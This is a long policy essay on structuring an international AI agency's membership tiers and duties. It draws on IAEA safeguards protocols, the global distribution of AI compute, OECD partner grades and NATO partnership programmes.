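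Many states took a long time to change their protocols. Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia did so only between July 2024 and June 2025, and 13 states still had the original text at the end of that period. The IAEA has now stopped drawing safeguards conclusions for such states. For 2024 it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had original protocols, Nuclear Engineering International reported. A government that keeps the original text therefore loses the IAEA's assurance that its nuclear material is in peaceful use. That gives it some reason to change, but the IAEA introduced this sanction almost two decades after its Board had identified the problem.

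An AI treaty could avoid the delay with one extra clause letting the board revise the standard exemption for all states, for instance after a year's notice. A state that rejected the new version would return to the full duties.

### Saudi Arabia's first reactor

Saudi Arabia showed the weakness of the original protocol most clearly. In November 2018 the kingdom announced that it had broken ground on its first reactor, a small research installation (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). It had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but the original protocol exempted it from inspections.

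This was legal because the 1974 rule kept the exemption in place until there was nuclear material in a facility, and a building site has none. Under the revised rule, the exemption would have ended when the kingdom decided to build. The kingdom still had the original text in 2024, despite what Ahmad (2024), of King Saud University, called significant developments in its nuclear energy programme.

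The Saudi energy minister announced in 2023 that the kingdom would give up the protocol. The exemption would have ended anyway if the kingdom had loaded fuel into the reactor, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. The government sent the IAEA its formal request in July 2024, when the reactor had still not started, according to the broadcaster VOA. The protocol ended within the following year.

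This reactor posed little danger. Its planned output was 100 kilowatts of heat, while a large power reactor produces around 3 million. Nothing in this record suggests that the kingdom was hiding material. The problem was that for more than five years, a state building a reactor had the exemption meant for states with almost no nuclear activity. This tends to happen when a rule takes effect only once the dangerous activity starts, because construction comes first.

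### Where the compute is

Compute is roughly comparable to uranium in that both are physical, fairly scarce and concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026.

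China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. An agency that counted chips would overstate China's capacity by a wide margin. The usual solution is to measure compute in H100-equivalents, or multiples of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. This does for chips roughly what the enrichment formula does for uranium. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

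Most other countries have very little AI computing capacity. Of the 33 countries in the Oxford count, 24 had hardware suited to training AI models. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls countries that can develop AI on their own soil "Compute North", those equipped mainly to run it "Compute South", and those with no meaningful capacity "Compute Desert", a group that includes most UN members.

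Countries' shares of AI compute change when it is counted by who controls it rather than where it is. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it located abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines 775 data centre projects outside the United States, including some still being planned. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, which the paper uses as a proxy for computing power. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up 11% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment value was 56%.

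These figures are rough. Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 36% of the value, and they stopped collecting data in 2024, before much of the recent building. They also thought their figures for Chinese companies were too low. Still, a country can clearly have a very large data centre on its soil and little say over what happens inside it.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, since many can be used remotely. The host country, the operator's home country and the customer's country can be three different states.

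### A small-compute protocol

An AI agency could offer its members a small-compute protocol modelled on the IAEA's revised small quantities protocol. The thresholds in this example are invented to show how the parts fit together.

A state would qualify if it had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents in total and had neither built nor approved any site with 5,000 or more. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 200 times the total limit.

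| Duty | Under the protocol | Above either threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a national office that answers to the agency | Applies | Applies |
| Declare AI computing sites | Once, with a yearly update | Every quarter, site by site |
| Report imports and exports of AI chips | Once a year | Every quarter |
| Give notice of a large new site | On the day the government approves it | The same, with technical plans |
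| Keep records of large training runs | Suspended | Applies |
| Accept inspections | Occasional visits to check the declaration | Routine inspections |

Every state in the examples that follow is a full member with one vote. The protocol changes only what it has to do.

#### State A has no large data centre

State A has 300 H100-equivalents, split between a university and a weather service. It files its declaration, names an official for the agency to call, and reports its chip imports each year. Inspectors might come once every few years to check the declaration.

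The import report is probably the most useful thing State A does, even though it holds few chips, because chips can pass through a country that never uses them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with large-scale smuggling, and it was visible only because both countries kept records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Even the low figure is 29 times the protocol's total limit. If State A imported 5,000 chips and declared 300, the agency would have a reason to ask where the rest had gone.

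Even light duties cost money to meet. The IAEA's guide for small states includes a model proposal for a €65,000 project to train the staff of a national nuclear regulator, with help from foreign experts. State A might need similar help before it could file an accurate report.

#### State B hosts a foreign company's data centre

State B's own institutions have 200 H100-equivalents. An American company runs a data centre there with 60,000 more, and most of its customers are abroad. No company in State B could train a frontier model. Its officials would sincerely say that the country lacks frontier capability.

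Whether they are right depends on what "lacks capability" means. State B has no developers and no control over the machines, but they are on its territory and someone could use them to train a powerful model. The IAEA's revised protocol counts nuclear material that a state has "within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere". If the AI protocol borrowed those words, the data centre would count towards both State B, where it is located, and the United States, because its operator is American.

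The double claim has a basis in international law. Richardson and colleagues explain that a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. Neither claim guarantees control, which depends on whether the government can enforce its orders and the company cooperates.

Making either state solely responsible would leave a gap. If State B were responsible, it would owe the agency records of training runs that it cannot see. If the United States were responsible, inspectors would still need State B's permission to enter. The worst outcome is a vague text that lets each government say the other is responsible, because 60,000 H100-equivalents would then fall outside the rules.

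Dividing the work between the two countries would be better. State B would declare the site, report the chips that arrive and let inspectors in. The United States would make the company keep records of large training runs and hand them over. If the company's home country had not joined the agency, State B would have to demand the records itself, as a condition of the company's permit. A small country might worry that the company would leave, but the company would have less to gain by moving if every other member set the same condition.

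State B would then have heavier duties for that one site and could keep the protocol for everything else. Under the IAEA model, the whole country loses its exemption at once. Treating the site separately seems fairer here, because State B's university laboratories are no more dangerous than they were before the American company arrived.

Hosting compute should not give State B extra power either. If the agency reserved board seats for the most advanced members and measured advancement by compute on national territory, State B could win a seat by renting out land and electricity. The agency should base seats on who develops the models and assign duties to everyone who could help inspect them.

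#### State C grows past the threshold

State C has 4,000 H100-equivalents in scattered sites and a growing AI industry. If its stock multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would reach the 10,000 limit in a year. Before then, in March, its government approves a new data centre designed to hold 20,000.

State C loses its exemption in March. It sends the agency the plans, and the two sides have until construction ends to agree on how inspections will work. Under a text like the IAEA's 1974 one, State C could have kept the exemption until the machines were in use, as Saudi Arabia could with its reactor. Late notice would be worse for AI, because a company can build a data centre in a fraction of the time the Saudi reactor took.

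State C's vote does not change, and the other members have no application to approve or block. State C agreed to the heavier duties when it joined. Its government may regret that now, but it could avoid those duties only by breaking the treaty or leaving the agency, which is much harder to explain than declining an invitation to move up from associate.

It could also try to cheat. Four companies might each build a site of 4,900, just under the limit for a single site, and together exceed the limit on the total. A very large site would be difficult to hide. According to its *AI data centers* page, Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Small scattered sites would be much harder to find, so the agency would depend on import records and visits for those.

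### Limits that go out of date

A threshold for compute will become outdated much faster than one for uranium. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a limit equal to 1% of a quarter's sales today would equal about 0.06% of a quarter's sales in three years. Chips used by ordinary hospitals and banks would start to put their countries over the limit, and soon the protocol would exempt hardly any countries.

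Raising the limit every year would be unsafe, because developers also learn to train equally capable models with less compute. The agency's board would need the power to move the threshold up or down. The IAEA's rules let its Board raise the quantity limits for all states but contain no provision for lowering them. This has mattered little because a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1974.

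Counting compute on national territory also misses developers that rent machines abroad. According to Epoch AI, American export controls generally permit Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, subject to some restrictions. A company in State A could similarly train a frontier model on rented machines abroad while State A declared 300 H100-equivalents and kept every exemption. The phrase "control anywhere" would cover that company only if renting a machine counts as controlling it. The protocol should therefore count large rentals towards the total of the state where the customer is based, and require the operator to report them, since State A's officials may not know about them.

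## Writing down the rights and duties of each tier

Scaled duties let a state with little compute join as a full member, but an AI agency would still need terms for states that refuse some obligations or fail to gain admission. A clause that let associates "take part in the agency's work" would leave whoever chaired the meeting to decide what associates could do. The drafter has to specify separately who may attend, speak, propose agenda items, hold office and vote, and which decisions bind each state.

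The OECD has written down the rights and duties of each tier for countries outside its 38 members. Under an older set of OECD rules, committees were to recommend non-members' participation "sparingly". In October 2012 the OECD's Council, its governing body, where all members sit, adopted a more welcoming resolution on partnerships, which it revised in July 2022. The revised text, OECD (2022), is only nine pages long, and an AI agency could copy much of it.

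### Three grades of partner

Under the resolution, a non-member that takes part in an OECD committee is a Partner and holds one of three grades. The fees in this table are the standard 2024 fees from the OECD's summary of the rules.

| | Invitee | Participant | Associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | One at a time, sometimes for certain agenda items only | All the committee's open meetings | All meetings, including confidential ones, with a few exceptions |
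| Speaking | When the chair allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Proposing agenda items | No | Yes | Yes |
| Office | None | None | May join the bureau, the small group that leads the committee |
| Decisions | No part | No part | Takes part |
| Do decisions bind it? | No | Only if it expressly agrees | Yes, unless it states otherwise |
| Conditions | Attend and contribute to the discussion | Contribute substantially and supply information | The same, plus statistics and adherence to the committee's main legal instruments |
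| Yearly fee for a committee | None | €13,800 | €26,000 or €65,800 |
| Ending the status | The committee stops inviting it | Twelve months' notice from either side | Twelve months' notice from either side |

The OECD calls its formal standards "legal instruments", though many are only recommendations. A country adheres to one by formally accepting it.

The rows on decisions and obligations belong together. An Associate helps make the committee's decisions, so they normally bind it. A Participant can argue its case but has no part in the decision, so the decision binds it only if it consents.

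The two grades also differ in what happens when a government doesn't reply. Suppose a committee agrees that everyone will publish a yearly figure for chip imports, and two partner governments, an Associate and a Participant, never answer the letter announcing it. The Associate has to publish the figure, but the Participant does not. Small ministries often have nobody free to answer such letters, so these defaults will apply in many cases.

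An OECD Associate has more power than most organisations give to a state with that title. The Council can even agree to let a committee call its Associates "members". The OECD assesses a country's policies before inviting it to become one. Associates still cannot join discussions about admitting a new OECD member, or about another country's adherence to an instrument they have not accepted themselves.

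### Getting into a committee

The OECD grants associate status by committee, not across the whole organisation. Each main committee decides which countries it wants and at what grade, then lists them in a participation plan for the Council to approve. A country can be an Associate in one committee, a Participant in another and absent from a third. This arrangement would suit an AI agency, whose members might welcome a state's help with technical standards but not trust it with the results of model evaluations.

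The Council and its standing committees are closed to partners. OECD recommendations are formally acts of the Council, so an Associate can help draft one but cannot vote on its adoption.

A country can get into a participation plan at the Council's initiative, at the committee's, or by applying. Applying is the riskiest route. The secretariat notifies the External Relations Committee, which handles dealings with non-members, and the application fails if a single member objects within 15 days, even without giving a reason. When a committee proposes the country instead, a member can use the same 15 days to ask for more time or a discussion. Proposals to add an Associate always go to a discussion. The Council decides by mutual agreement, so one member could still block the country, but it would have to do so in front of the others. A government that wants a seat should therefore seek a committee's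 support before applying.

A veto of this kind is tolerable among 38 countries that agree on many issues. In an agency with 150 members, at least one would object to almost every interesting applicant. The drafter could keep the 15-day procedure for routine cases but require written objections, with reasons, from several members to block an applicant.

The committee must give reasons only when it has regularly invited a country for four years or more and still does not propose it as a Participant, and it must give them in the participation plan. This gives an Invitee a little protection against being left at the bottom through neglect, but any reason will do. The published plans of two committees, on trade and on reviews of national economies, list several countries that have been Invitees since 2013 but do not explain why. Those countries may have attended too seldom to trigger the rule,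 or the explanations may be in papers that only the Council sees.

### Confidentiality, fees and notice

Invitees and Participants have to leave when the committee's chair marks a discussion as confidential. The resolution does not define what counts as confidential, so a chair could make a Participant's right to attend almost worthless by marking most of the agenda confidential. The chair of an AI agency's committee would constantly be tempted to do this, because almost anything about an advanced model can look sensitive. The agency's rules should list the confidential categories, such as unreleased test results and the weaknesses of particular data centres, and leave everything else open.

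The OECD charges every Associate in a committee the same fee, whatever the size of its economy. In 2024, it charged Brazil and Mauritius €9,000 each for work on its investment declaration, a set of commitments on how governments and multinational companies behave. Fees rise automatically with French inflation. This protects partners from sudden increases, which is useful to a government with no vote on the budget.

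Either side can end Participant or Associate status with twelve months' notice, but a partner that repeatedly fails to pay or to do its share can lose its place sooner. On 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Council stopped inviting Russia to committees where it was an Invitee. On 8 March it suspended Russia without notice wherever it held a higher grade, including on a committee it had joined in 1995. Most members of an AI agency would want that power, but partners would trust a promise of notice more if the rules listed the grounds for suspension without it.

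### How five large economies became Key Partners

In May 2007, OECD ministers started a new round of accession talks, through which countries become full members. They also decided to strengthen cooperation with Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa "with a view to possible membership". The members' share of the world economy was shrinking as these five economies grew, and OECD standards would count for less if the five ignored them. In 2010 the Council told committees to deepen their work with the five countries, and by 2012 all the committees had revised their strategies accordingly, according to an OECD paper on the programme.

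A Key Partner has priority for the three grades of Invitee, Participant and Associate, but the status is not itself a fourth grade. Committees must try to work with a Key Partner, and can make it an Invitee or a Participant without asking the Council first. They still need the Council's approval to make it an Associate.

Three published OECD plans show how much the written rights and duties vary: the *Participation Plan Investment Committee*, last updated in September 2024; the *Participation Plan Trade Committee*, updated in November 2025; and the *Participation Plan Economic and Development Review Committee*, which covers the reviews of national economies.

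| Country | Investment | Trade | Economic reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Associate for the investment declaration and responsible business; Participant in the rest | Participant; Invitee on export credits | Attends as a candidate for membership |
| China | Invitee | Invitee | Invitee |
| India | Invitee | Invitee | Invitee |
| Indonesia | Associate in one project; attends the rest as a candidate | Attends as a candidate; Invitee on export credits | Attends as a candidate |
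| South Africa | Invitee | Participant in two working parties; Invitee in the rest | Invitee |

Candidates for membership can attend all discussions except confidential ones and read the papers, but have no part in decisions.

In July 2009 the Council invited all five Key Partners to become Associates in the Investment Committee's Freedom of Investment Roundtable, where governments discuss their policies on foreign investment. Indonesia accepted in October, but fifteen years later the other four still had not. The roundtable charges Associates nothing, so cost was not the obstacle. As Invitees, China, India and South Africa could already attend when the committee asked them, and its conclusions did not bind them. Moving up to Associate would have brought them obligations and perhaps little else that they wanted.

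### Where the five stand now

The OECD's *Members and partners* still lists Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa as Key Partners. Of these, only Brazil and Indonesia are candidates for membership.

Brazil applied to join the OECD in May 2017, and the OECD Council invited it to start talks in January 2022. According to Agência Brasil (2022), the government then had 972 officials from 26 ministries compare Brazilian policy with OECD standards. According to the Brazilian government's *Brazil advances in access to the OECD*, they worked through 230 instruments one by one to prepare for reviews by 26 committees and working groups.

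The next government was less keen. Its finance minister, Fernando Haddad, told reporters at Davos that a working group would study the terms before President Lula made a decision, but The Brazilian Report found that no such group formally existed. The reviews were still under way in July 2023, when campaigners sent the OECD new research for them, according to OECD Watch's *Advocacy on Brazil's accession*. The campaigners wanted the OECD to refuse Brazil membership until the country closed gaps in its rules that let companies exploit protected land. In November 2025 the Trade Committee's plan still listed Brazil as a candidate.

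Indonesia started later but is moving faster. The OECD Council opened talks in February 2024 and adopted a roadmap for them five weeks later. Indonesia aims to join in 2028. Almira (2026), in *RI Akan Jadi Negara ASEAN Pertama di OECD, Proses Aksesi Capai 80%*, puts its progress at 80%. That looks generous, since the same article counts 25 committee discussions so far, 19 due by the end of 2026 and 40 more planned for 2027. Indonesia Tribune's *Indonesia Advances OECD Accession to Boost National Competitiveness* (2026) lists the Trade Committee's April meeting among those to prepare for. The deputy finance minister gives a more precise figure, saying Indonesia fully complies with about 68% of the 42 instruments on public finance and the financial sector. The government is also preparing laws on foreign bribery, competition and statistics to meet the OECD's terms.

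### Did the status bring them closer to OECD standards?

The OECD's *Key Partners* lists "gradual alignment" with OECD standards as an aim of Key Partner status, and the OECD says its continuing engagement is achieving this alignment. The best evidence is in a progress report for ministers, OECD (2018). The OECD had an interest in presenting the programme well, so the weaknesses it admits in the report are believable.

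The status arguably worked. By 2018 Brazil had adhered to 38 of the OECD's 239 legal instruments, asked to adhere to another 76, and held places in 26 committees, projects and programmes. Each of the five was involved in around 300 of the 698 pieces of work the OECD planned for 2017 and 2018. Together they had paid the OECD €31.2 million over 11 years, and China's yearly payments rose from about €240,000 to €2.7 million. Two of the five are now trying to become members, as the ministers had hoped in 2007.

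The other countries had adhered to far fewer instruments: South Africa to 19, India to 12, Indonesia to 11 and China to seven. One of these adherences was almost automatic, because the OECD counted the G20 leaders' endorsement of its corporate governance principles as adherence. The Key Partners had also not formally accepted 42 invitations to become a Participant or an Associate, and South Africa had accepted no new place since 2013.

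Several countries without the status had adhered to more instruments: Argentina to 36, Peru to 30, Kazakhstan to 28 and Morocco to 24. Argentina and Peru were seeking membership. Peru, Kazakhstan and Morocco had completed or were following a country programme, a set of reviews and reforms designed around OECD standards. The comparison is a little unfair, because the OECD chose the Key Partners for their size, and China has less need of the OECD's approval than Peru does. It still suggests that Key Partner status was not what led governments to adhere.

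The timing of Brazil's commitments supports the same conclusion. Brazil became an Associate for the investment declaration in 1997, ten years before it became a Key Partner, and it asked to adhere to the 76 extra instruments to support its application for membership. Indonesia is writing its new laws because it wants to join. Six of the eight candidates in the Trade Committee's plan were never Key Partners, so a country can become a candidate without the title.

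The status probably helped officials from the five countries learn how the OECD works, which may have made two applications more likely. But the prospect of full membership accounted for most of the progress on standards. An AI agency should not expect a title and many invitations to change how a large country regulates its developers.

Associate status has a better claim, at least where it carries a specific duty. Brazil is not a member of the OECD, but it belongs to the OECD's Working Group on Bribery and has submitted to the group's review of whether countries enforce the convention against bribing foreign officials. The group approved its latest follow-up report on Brazil in March 2026 (OECD, 2026).

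### Splitting the functions of an AI agency

The OECD's method works for an AI agency if the drafter goes through it function by function, because the agency would handle more dangerous material than the OECD does. For each function, there are four things to settle:

1. What may the state see, say and decide?
2. What must it do in return?
3. Who gets hurt if it has the right without the duty, or the duty without the right?
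4. What happens if it says nothing?

The table keeps the OECD's three grades so that the two sets of rules are easy to compare. It is meant for testing which rights can be granted without the others, and a complete set of tiers would need more detail.

| Function | Invitee | Participant | Associate | Safe to split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Comments on a draft when asked | Attends and submits drafts | Helps decide; a standard binds it unless it opts out | Yes |
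| Model evaluations | Reads public summaries | Lends experts and sees non-confidential results | Helps choose the tests; sees confidential results if its security is good enough | Partly |
| Incident reports | Gets urgent warnings | Gets urgent warnings and may file reports | Reads detailed reports and must file its own | Yes, except for urgent warnings |
| Inspections | No role | No role without a separate agreement | Accepts inspections and votes on changes to the rules for them | No |
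| Budget | Pays nothing | Pays a fixed fee | Pays a larger fixed fee and helps decide how its committees spend it | Partly |
| Elections | No role | No role | Votes for committee chairs and may be one | For committees only |

#### Technical standards

Standards are the easiest function to share. If the agency agrees on a common format for describing a model's test results and one Associate prefers its own, the damage is small and falls mostly on that country's developers. The agency also gains from including more countries, since a standard is more likely to spread if many countries helped write it.

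An Associate could abuse the opt-out by weakening a standard during the negotiations and then declining to follow it. The rules could make each Associate declare before the final vote whether it will accept the result, and let only those that will accept it take part in the vote.

Some standards that look technical are policy choices. For example, setting the number of H100-equivalents at which routine inspections begin means choosing which countries to inspect, so that number belongs with the rules on inspections.

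#### Model evaluations

An evaluation involves a test method, a result and access to the model. The agency can publish many of its methods. It would have to protect the questions that test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because a developer that saw them could train a model to pass. The agency can release summaries of results and restrict the details.

A state's cybersecurity matters more than its tier when the agency shares confidential results. A full member with poor cybersecurity could leak a dangerous result as easily as an Associate. Adan and colleagues had the same worry about the institutes' network. The agency should set one security test for confidential results and apply it to every state. It could let only its own evaluators access the models, so that no government gained access through membership.

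#### Incident reports

Urgent warnings should go to every country, including those with no status. Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in software that hospitals use in 60 countries, 20 of which are full members. If the agency warns only those 20, their hospitals install a fix, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Hospitals in the other 40 countries are then in more danger than before, and an infection there could spread to the members.

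Detailed reports may contain a company's secrets or instructions that someone could misuse, and few governments need them within hours, so the agency can reserve them for states that file their own. This gives an outside state a reason to accept the duty to report, and a state that refuses still gets the warning.

#### Inspections

The OECD's rules would fail for inspections. An OECD Associate can say that a decision does not bind it, and the committee carries on with one fewer country following a guideline. If an Associate of an AI agency could do the same after a vote on inspections, it could help decide what inspectors may see in other countries and then keep them out of its own. The agency would have to remove this opt-out for inspections.

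The IAEA has let India, Israel and Pakistan vote without opening all their nuclear facilities to inspection. An AI agency has more reason to avoid such an arrangement, because the states most likely to use it would be those with the most advanced models.

The opposite problem arises when a state accepts inspections but has no say over them. This can work if the terms are fixed, as in a safeguards agreement, which the IAEA cannot rewrite on its own. It becomes dangerous if other states can change the rules later. For example, an Associate might agree to one inspection a year, and other states might then vote, at a meeting it could not attend, to require four inspections and the records of every large training run.

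An inspected state needs either a vote on changes to the inspection rules or the right to refuse those changes. A vote is better for the agency, since a right of refusal could leave old rules in force in some countries for decades, as happened with the IAEA's small quantities protocols. The state also needs to see the evidence against it and speak when the board considers its case. If the founders are unwilling to give an Associate these rights, they should not ask it to accept inspections under rules they can change.

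#### Budget and elections

A state can reasonably pay a fixed fee without voting on the whole budget, because it knows the price and can leave if the fee stops being worth it. Paying a share of the agency's costs is riskier, because the full members could start an expensive programme and send the Associate part of the bill. For most committees, the OECD gives Associates something in return for paying more than Participants. The part of their fee equal to a Participant's goes into the general budget, and the rest goes to the committee they joined, where they help make the decisions.

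Associates can also vote for a committee's chair, or serve as one, without much risk. Only full members should elect the governing board and the head of the agency, or vote on admitting new members. Those decisions affect every other rule, and an associate that took part in them would have most of a full member's power with only some of the duties.

This leaves Associates exposed, because people they cannot elect can rewrite their status. The OECD's partners are in that position now. The Council revised the partnership resolution in 2022, and no partner had a vote. An AI agency could leave most of the detail to a similar, easily updated resolution and put a few guarantees in the founding treaty, where the board could not remove them. A sensible minimum would be urgent warnings, a hearing before any finding of a breach, twelve months' notice, and a say in any new inspection duty.

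## Individual agreements for states that refuse the main commitment

The OECD offers three standard grades of partnership. Standard grades work less well for states that like most of an organisation's work but reject its central obligation, because each wants to leave out something different. NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European countries, has handled this since 1994 by negotiating a separate programme with each partner.

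NATO's central obligation is collective defence. Under Article 5 of its founding treaty, members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. This obligation does not apply between members and partners, but partners can negotiate over almost everything else that NATO does.

### What NATO's partners agree to

NATO aimed Partnership for Peace, the original programme, mainly at the formerly communist states of Europe. Every partner signs the same short Framework Document and then tells NATO what it plans to do and which forces it could offer. NATO proposes exercises and other activities, and the two sides agree on an individual programme.

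The Framework Document contains commitments that no partner can drop. Partners undertake to be open about their defence budgets, keep their armed forces under democratic control, respect existing borders and settle disputes peacefully. They also undertake to be ready for peacekeeping, but only "subject to constitutional considerations", which accommodates neutral states. They pay their own costs. In return, they train with NATO forces and receive the technical data they need to work alongside them.

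In the same document, NATO promises to consult any active partner that sees a direct threat to its territory, independence or security, but does not promise to act after the consultation. The Congressional Research Service's *Partnership For Peace*, written for the US Congress in 1994, said that the programme could lead to membership but did not promise it, and that relations with Russia would probably decide which partners NATO admitted.

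NATO later added more demanding programmes for partners that wanted them.

| Programme | Began | What the partner does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and Review Process | 1995 | Describes its forces, agrees goals and accepts an assessment, in a two-year cycle | Help with military reform and with meeting NATO standards |
| Membership Action Plan | 1999 | Writes a yearly programme of reforms | Advice and a yearly meeting with all the members |
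| Enhanced opportunities | 2014 | Makes large and sustained contributions to NATO's work | Closer cooperation, designed around those contributions |
| Individually Tailored Partnership Programme | 2021 | Agrees objectives and goals for four years | A single plan that covers all its cooperation with NATO |

The Planning and Review Process is voluntary, but a country that wants to join NATO has to take part. Each partner fills in a survey about its forces and budget, then negotiates goals with NATO staff and discusses them with the members. Both sides must approve the goals and the later assessment. NATO's *Planning and Review Process* lists fourteen participating countries as of May 2025, including Kazakhstan and Tunisia, which are not candidates for membership.

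NATO's Membership Action Plan is for countries that do want to join. NATO stated in the plan's founding text that taking part did not imply any timetable or "any guarantee of eventual membership", but eleven participants had joined by 2020. Bosnia and Herzegovina, which NATO invited into the plan in 2010, was still in it in 2024, and NATO's *Membership Action Plan (MAP)* identifies the registration of military property to the state as the remaining obstacle.

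NATO grants enhanced opportunities status to partners for what they contribute, whether or not they hope to join the alliance. The first holders were Australia, Finland, Georgia, Jordan and Sweden, and Ukraine followed in 2020, according to NATO's *Partnership Interoperability Initiative*. Australia and Jordan could not use the status as a step towards membership, because NATO's treaty lets members invite only European states.

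By 2021 a partner could have several overlapping documents with NATO, so the members decided to combine them into one. According to NATO's *Individually Tailored Partnership Programmes*, the two sides first agree on objectives and goals, and NATO then lists the activities it will undertake to support them. NATO assesses progress in the second year, adjusts the activities, and assesses the results in the fourth year. Partners can choose from a menu of about 1,400 activities. An AI agency could avoid overlapping documents by using a single one for each partner from the beginning.

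### Finland and Sweden: ready before they wanted to join

Finland and Sweden were NATO partners for almost three decades without applying for membership. They applied together on 18 May 2022, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO invited them to join at the end of June. They completed their accession talks on 4 July, and the members signed the accession protocols the next day.

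Montenegro, by contrast, took more than five months to go from invitation to signed protocol, according to the dates in NATO's *Enlargement and Article 10*. The war gave everyone a reason to hurry with Finland and Sweden, so partnership does not fully explain their speed. But accession talks test whether a country can meet NATO's political, legal and military obligations, and both countries had been working to NATO's standards for years.

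Readiness did not help with the last step, ratification by every member. Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden eleven months later, although they had finished their talks on the same day. While they waited, both could attend NATO meetings as invitees, but Article 5 did not yet cover them.

The invasion made the two countries want to join, which partnership had already prepared them to do. A government that refuses AI inspections for years might change its mind just as quickly after a serious accident. If its officials already used the agency's reporting formats and knew its evaluators, it could join in weeks.

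### Austria, Ireland and Switzerland: partners by choice

Austria, Ireland and Switzerland are militarily neutral and take part in NATO's Planning and Review Process. None of them was among the three countries that NATO listed in October 2024 as wanting to join, so they evidently still object to collective defence despite their long partnership with the alliance.

States that refuse the main commitment still benefit from the review process, which helps their forces work with others on EU and UN missions as well as NATO ones. This matters to a country with only one small army to send. These states have no vote in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, and have not asked for one.

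States can also leave easily. Malta joined Partnership for Peace in 1995, suspended its participation the following year and returned in 2008, according to NATO's *Partnership for Peace programme*. A neutral government can defend such an arrangement at home because it can leave at any time and has never agreed to fight.

### Georgia and Ukraine: a promise without a date

NATO's leaders met in Bucharest on 3 April 2008 and considered five countries that hoped to join. The *Bucharest Summit Declaration* (2008) set a timetable for Albania and Croatia, with accession protocols due by the end of July. It gave Macedonia one condition, which was to settle its dispute with Greece over Macedonia's name. It said that Georgia and Ukraine "will become members of NATO", but gave no date and no condition that would bring the promise into effect.

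Albania and Croatia joined a year later. Macedonia settled the dispute in 2018, changed its name to North Macedonia and joined in 2020. Georgia and Ukraine are still not members.

The leaders did not even admit Georgia and Ukraine to the Membership Action Plan, which they called the next step. The Czech foreign minister, Karel Schwarzenberg, said in RFE/RL's *NATO* that Germany and the United States arrived strictly opposed over the plan and agreed to leave the decision to foreign ministers in December. Poland's president pushed for a stronger commitment to eventual membership. So the declaration used firm language about the future even though the leaders disagreed about what to do next. In December the ministers offered both countries more help but left open whether to admit them to the plan.

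By then Russia had fought a war with Georgia, in August 2008. It annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. How far the Bucharest promise contributed to these conflicts is bitterly disputed.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer is the best-known advocate of the view that NATO's expansion towards Ukraine provoked Russia. NATO's position is that enlargement threatens no country and that outsiders have no say in it. The war in Georgia began four months after the Bucharest summit, which fits Mearsheimer's account. Russia's annexation of Crimea fits it less well, because Ukraine had a policy of non-alignment from 2010 to 2014 and was not seeking membership. Defenders of this view can reply that NATO had never withdrawn its promise of membership and that a pro-Western government had just taken power in Kyiv.

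Others think the mistake was to promise membership and then hesitate. On this reading, NATO told Russia that two of its neighbours would one day have protection, then refused to start the process, which showed that they did not have it yet. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, was not attacked while it waited to join. But it waited less than a year, and much of the Russian army was busy in Ukraine, so its case is only weak evidence for the argument.

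The promise may also have made little difference, because Russia might have used force to keep its neighbours under its influence whatever NATO said. NATO had never promised Moldova membership, yet Russia had kept troops there for two decades, as *The NATO Russia Council* (Lunn, 2013) noted.

The order of events cannot show which reading is correct. But the Bucharest wording looks bad on either of the first two, because it gave Russia a reason or an opportunity to act early and gave Georgia and Ukraine no protection. On the third reading, it was merely ineffective.

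Ordinary partnership had more practical value than the promise of membership. NATO has helped train and equip tens of thousands of Ukrainian troops since 2014. Its members now provide 99% of Ukraine's military aid, according to NATO's *Relations with Ukraine*, and have pledged €70 billion for 2026. None of this required Ukraine to be a future member. But neither partnership nor the Framework Document's rule on borders stopped Russia from invading, even though Russia had also joined Partnership for Peace and accepted that rule.

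#### Eighteen years of new wording

NATO has restated the promise many times. In 2023 its members dropped the requirement for a Membership Action Plan and said they would invite Ukraine "when Allies agree and conditions are met", without listing the conditions. CSIS's *What Happened at NATO's Vilnius Summit?* attributes the caution to a wish to avoid escalating the war. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the lack of a time frame "unprecedented and absurd", as Agence Europe's *Allies promise to invite Ukraine to join subject to conditions* reported. According to the New Europe Center (2026), a think tank in Kyiv, NATO's encouragement had already become material for memes after 2014, and many Ukrainians had stopped taking it seriously.

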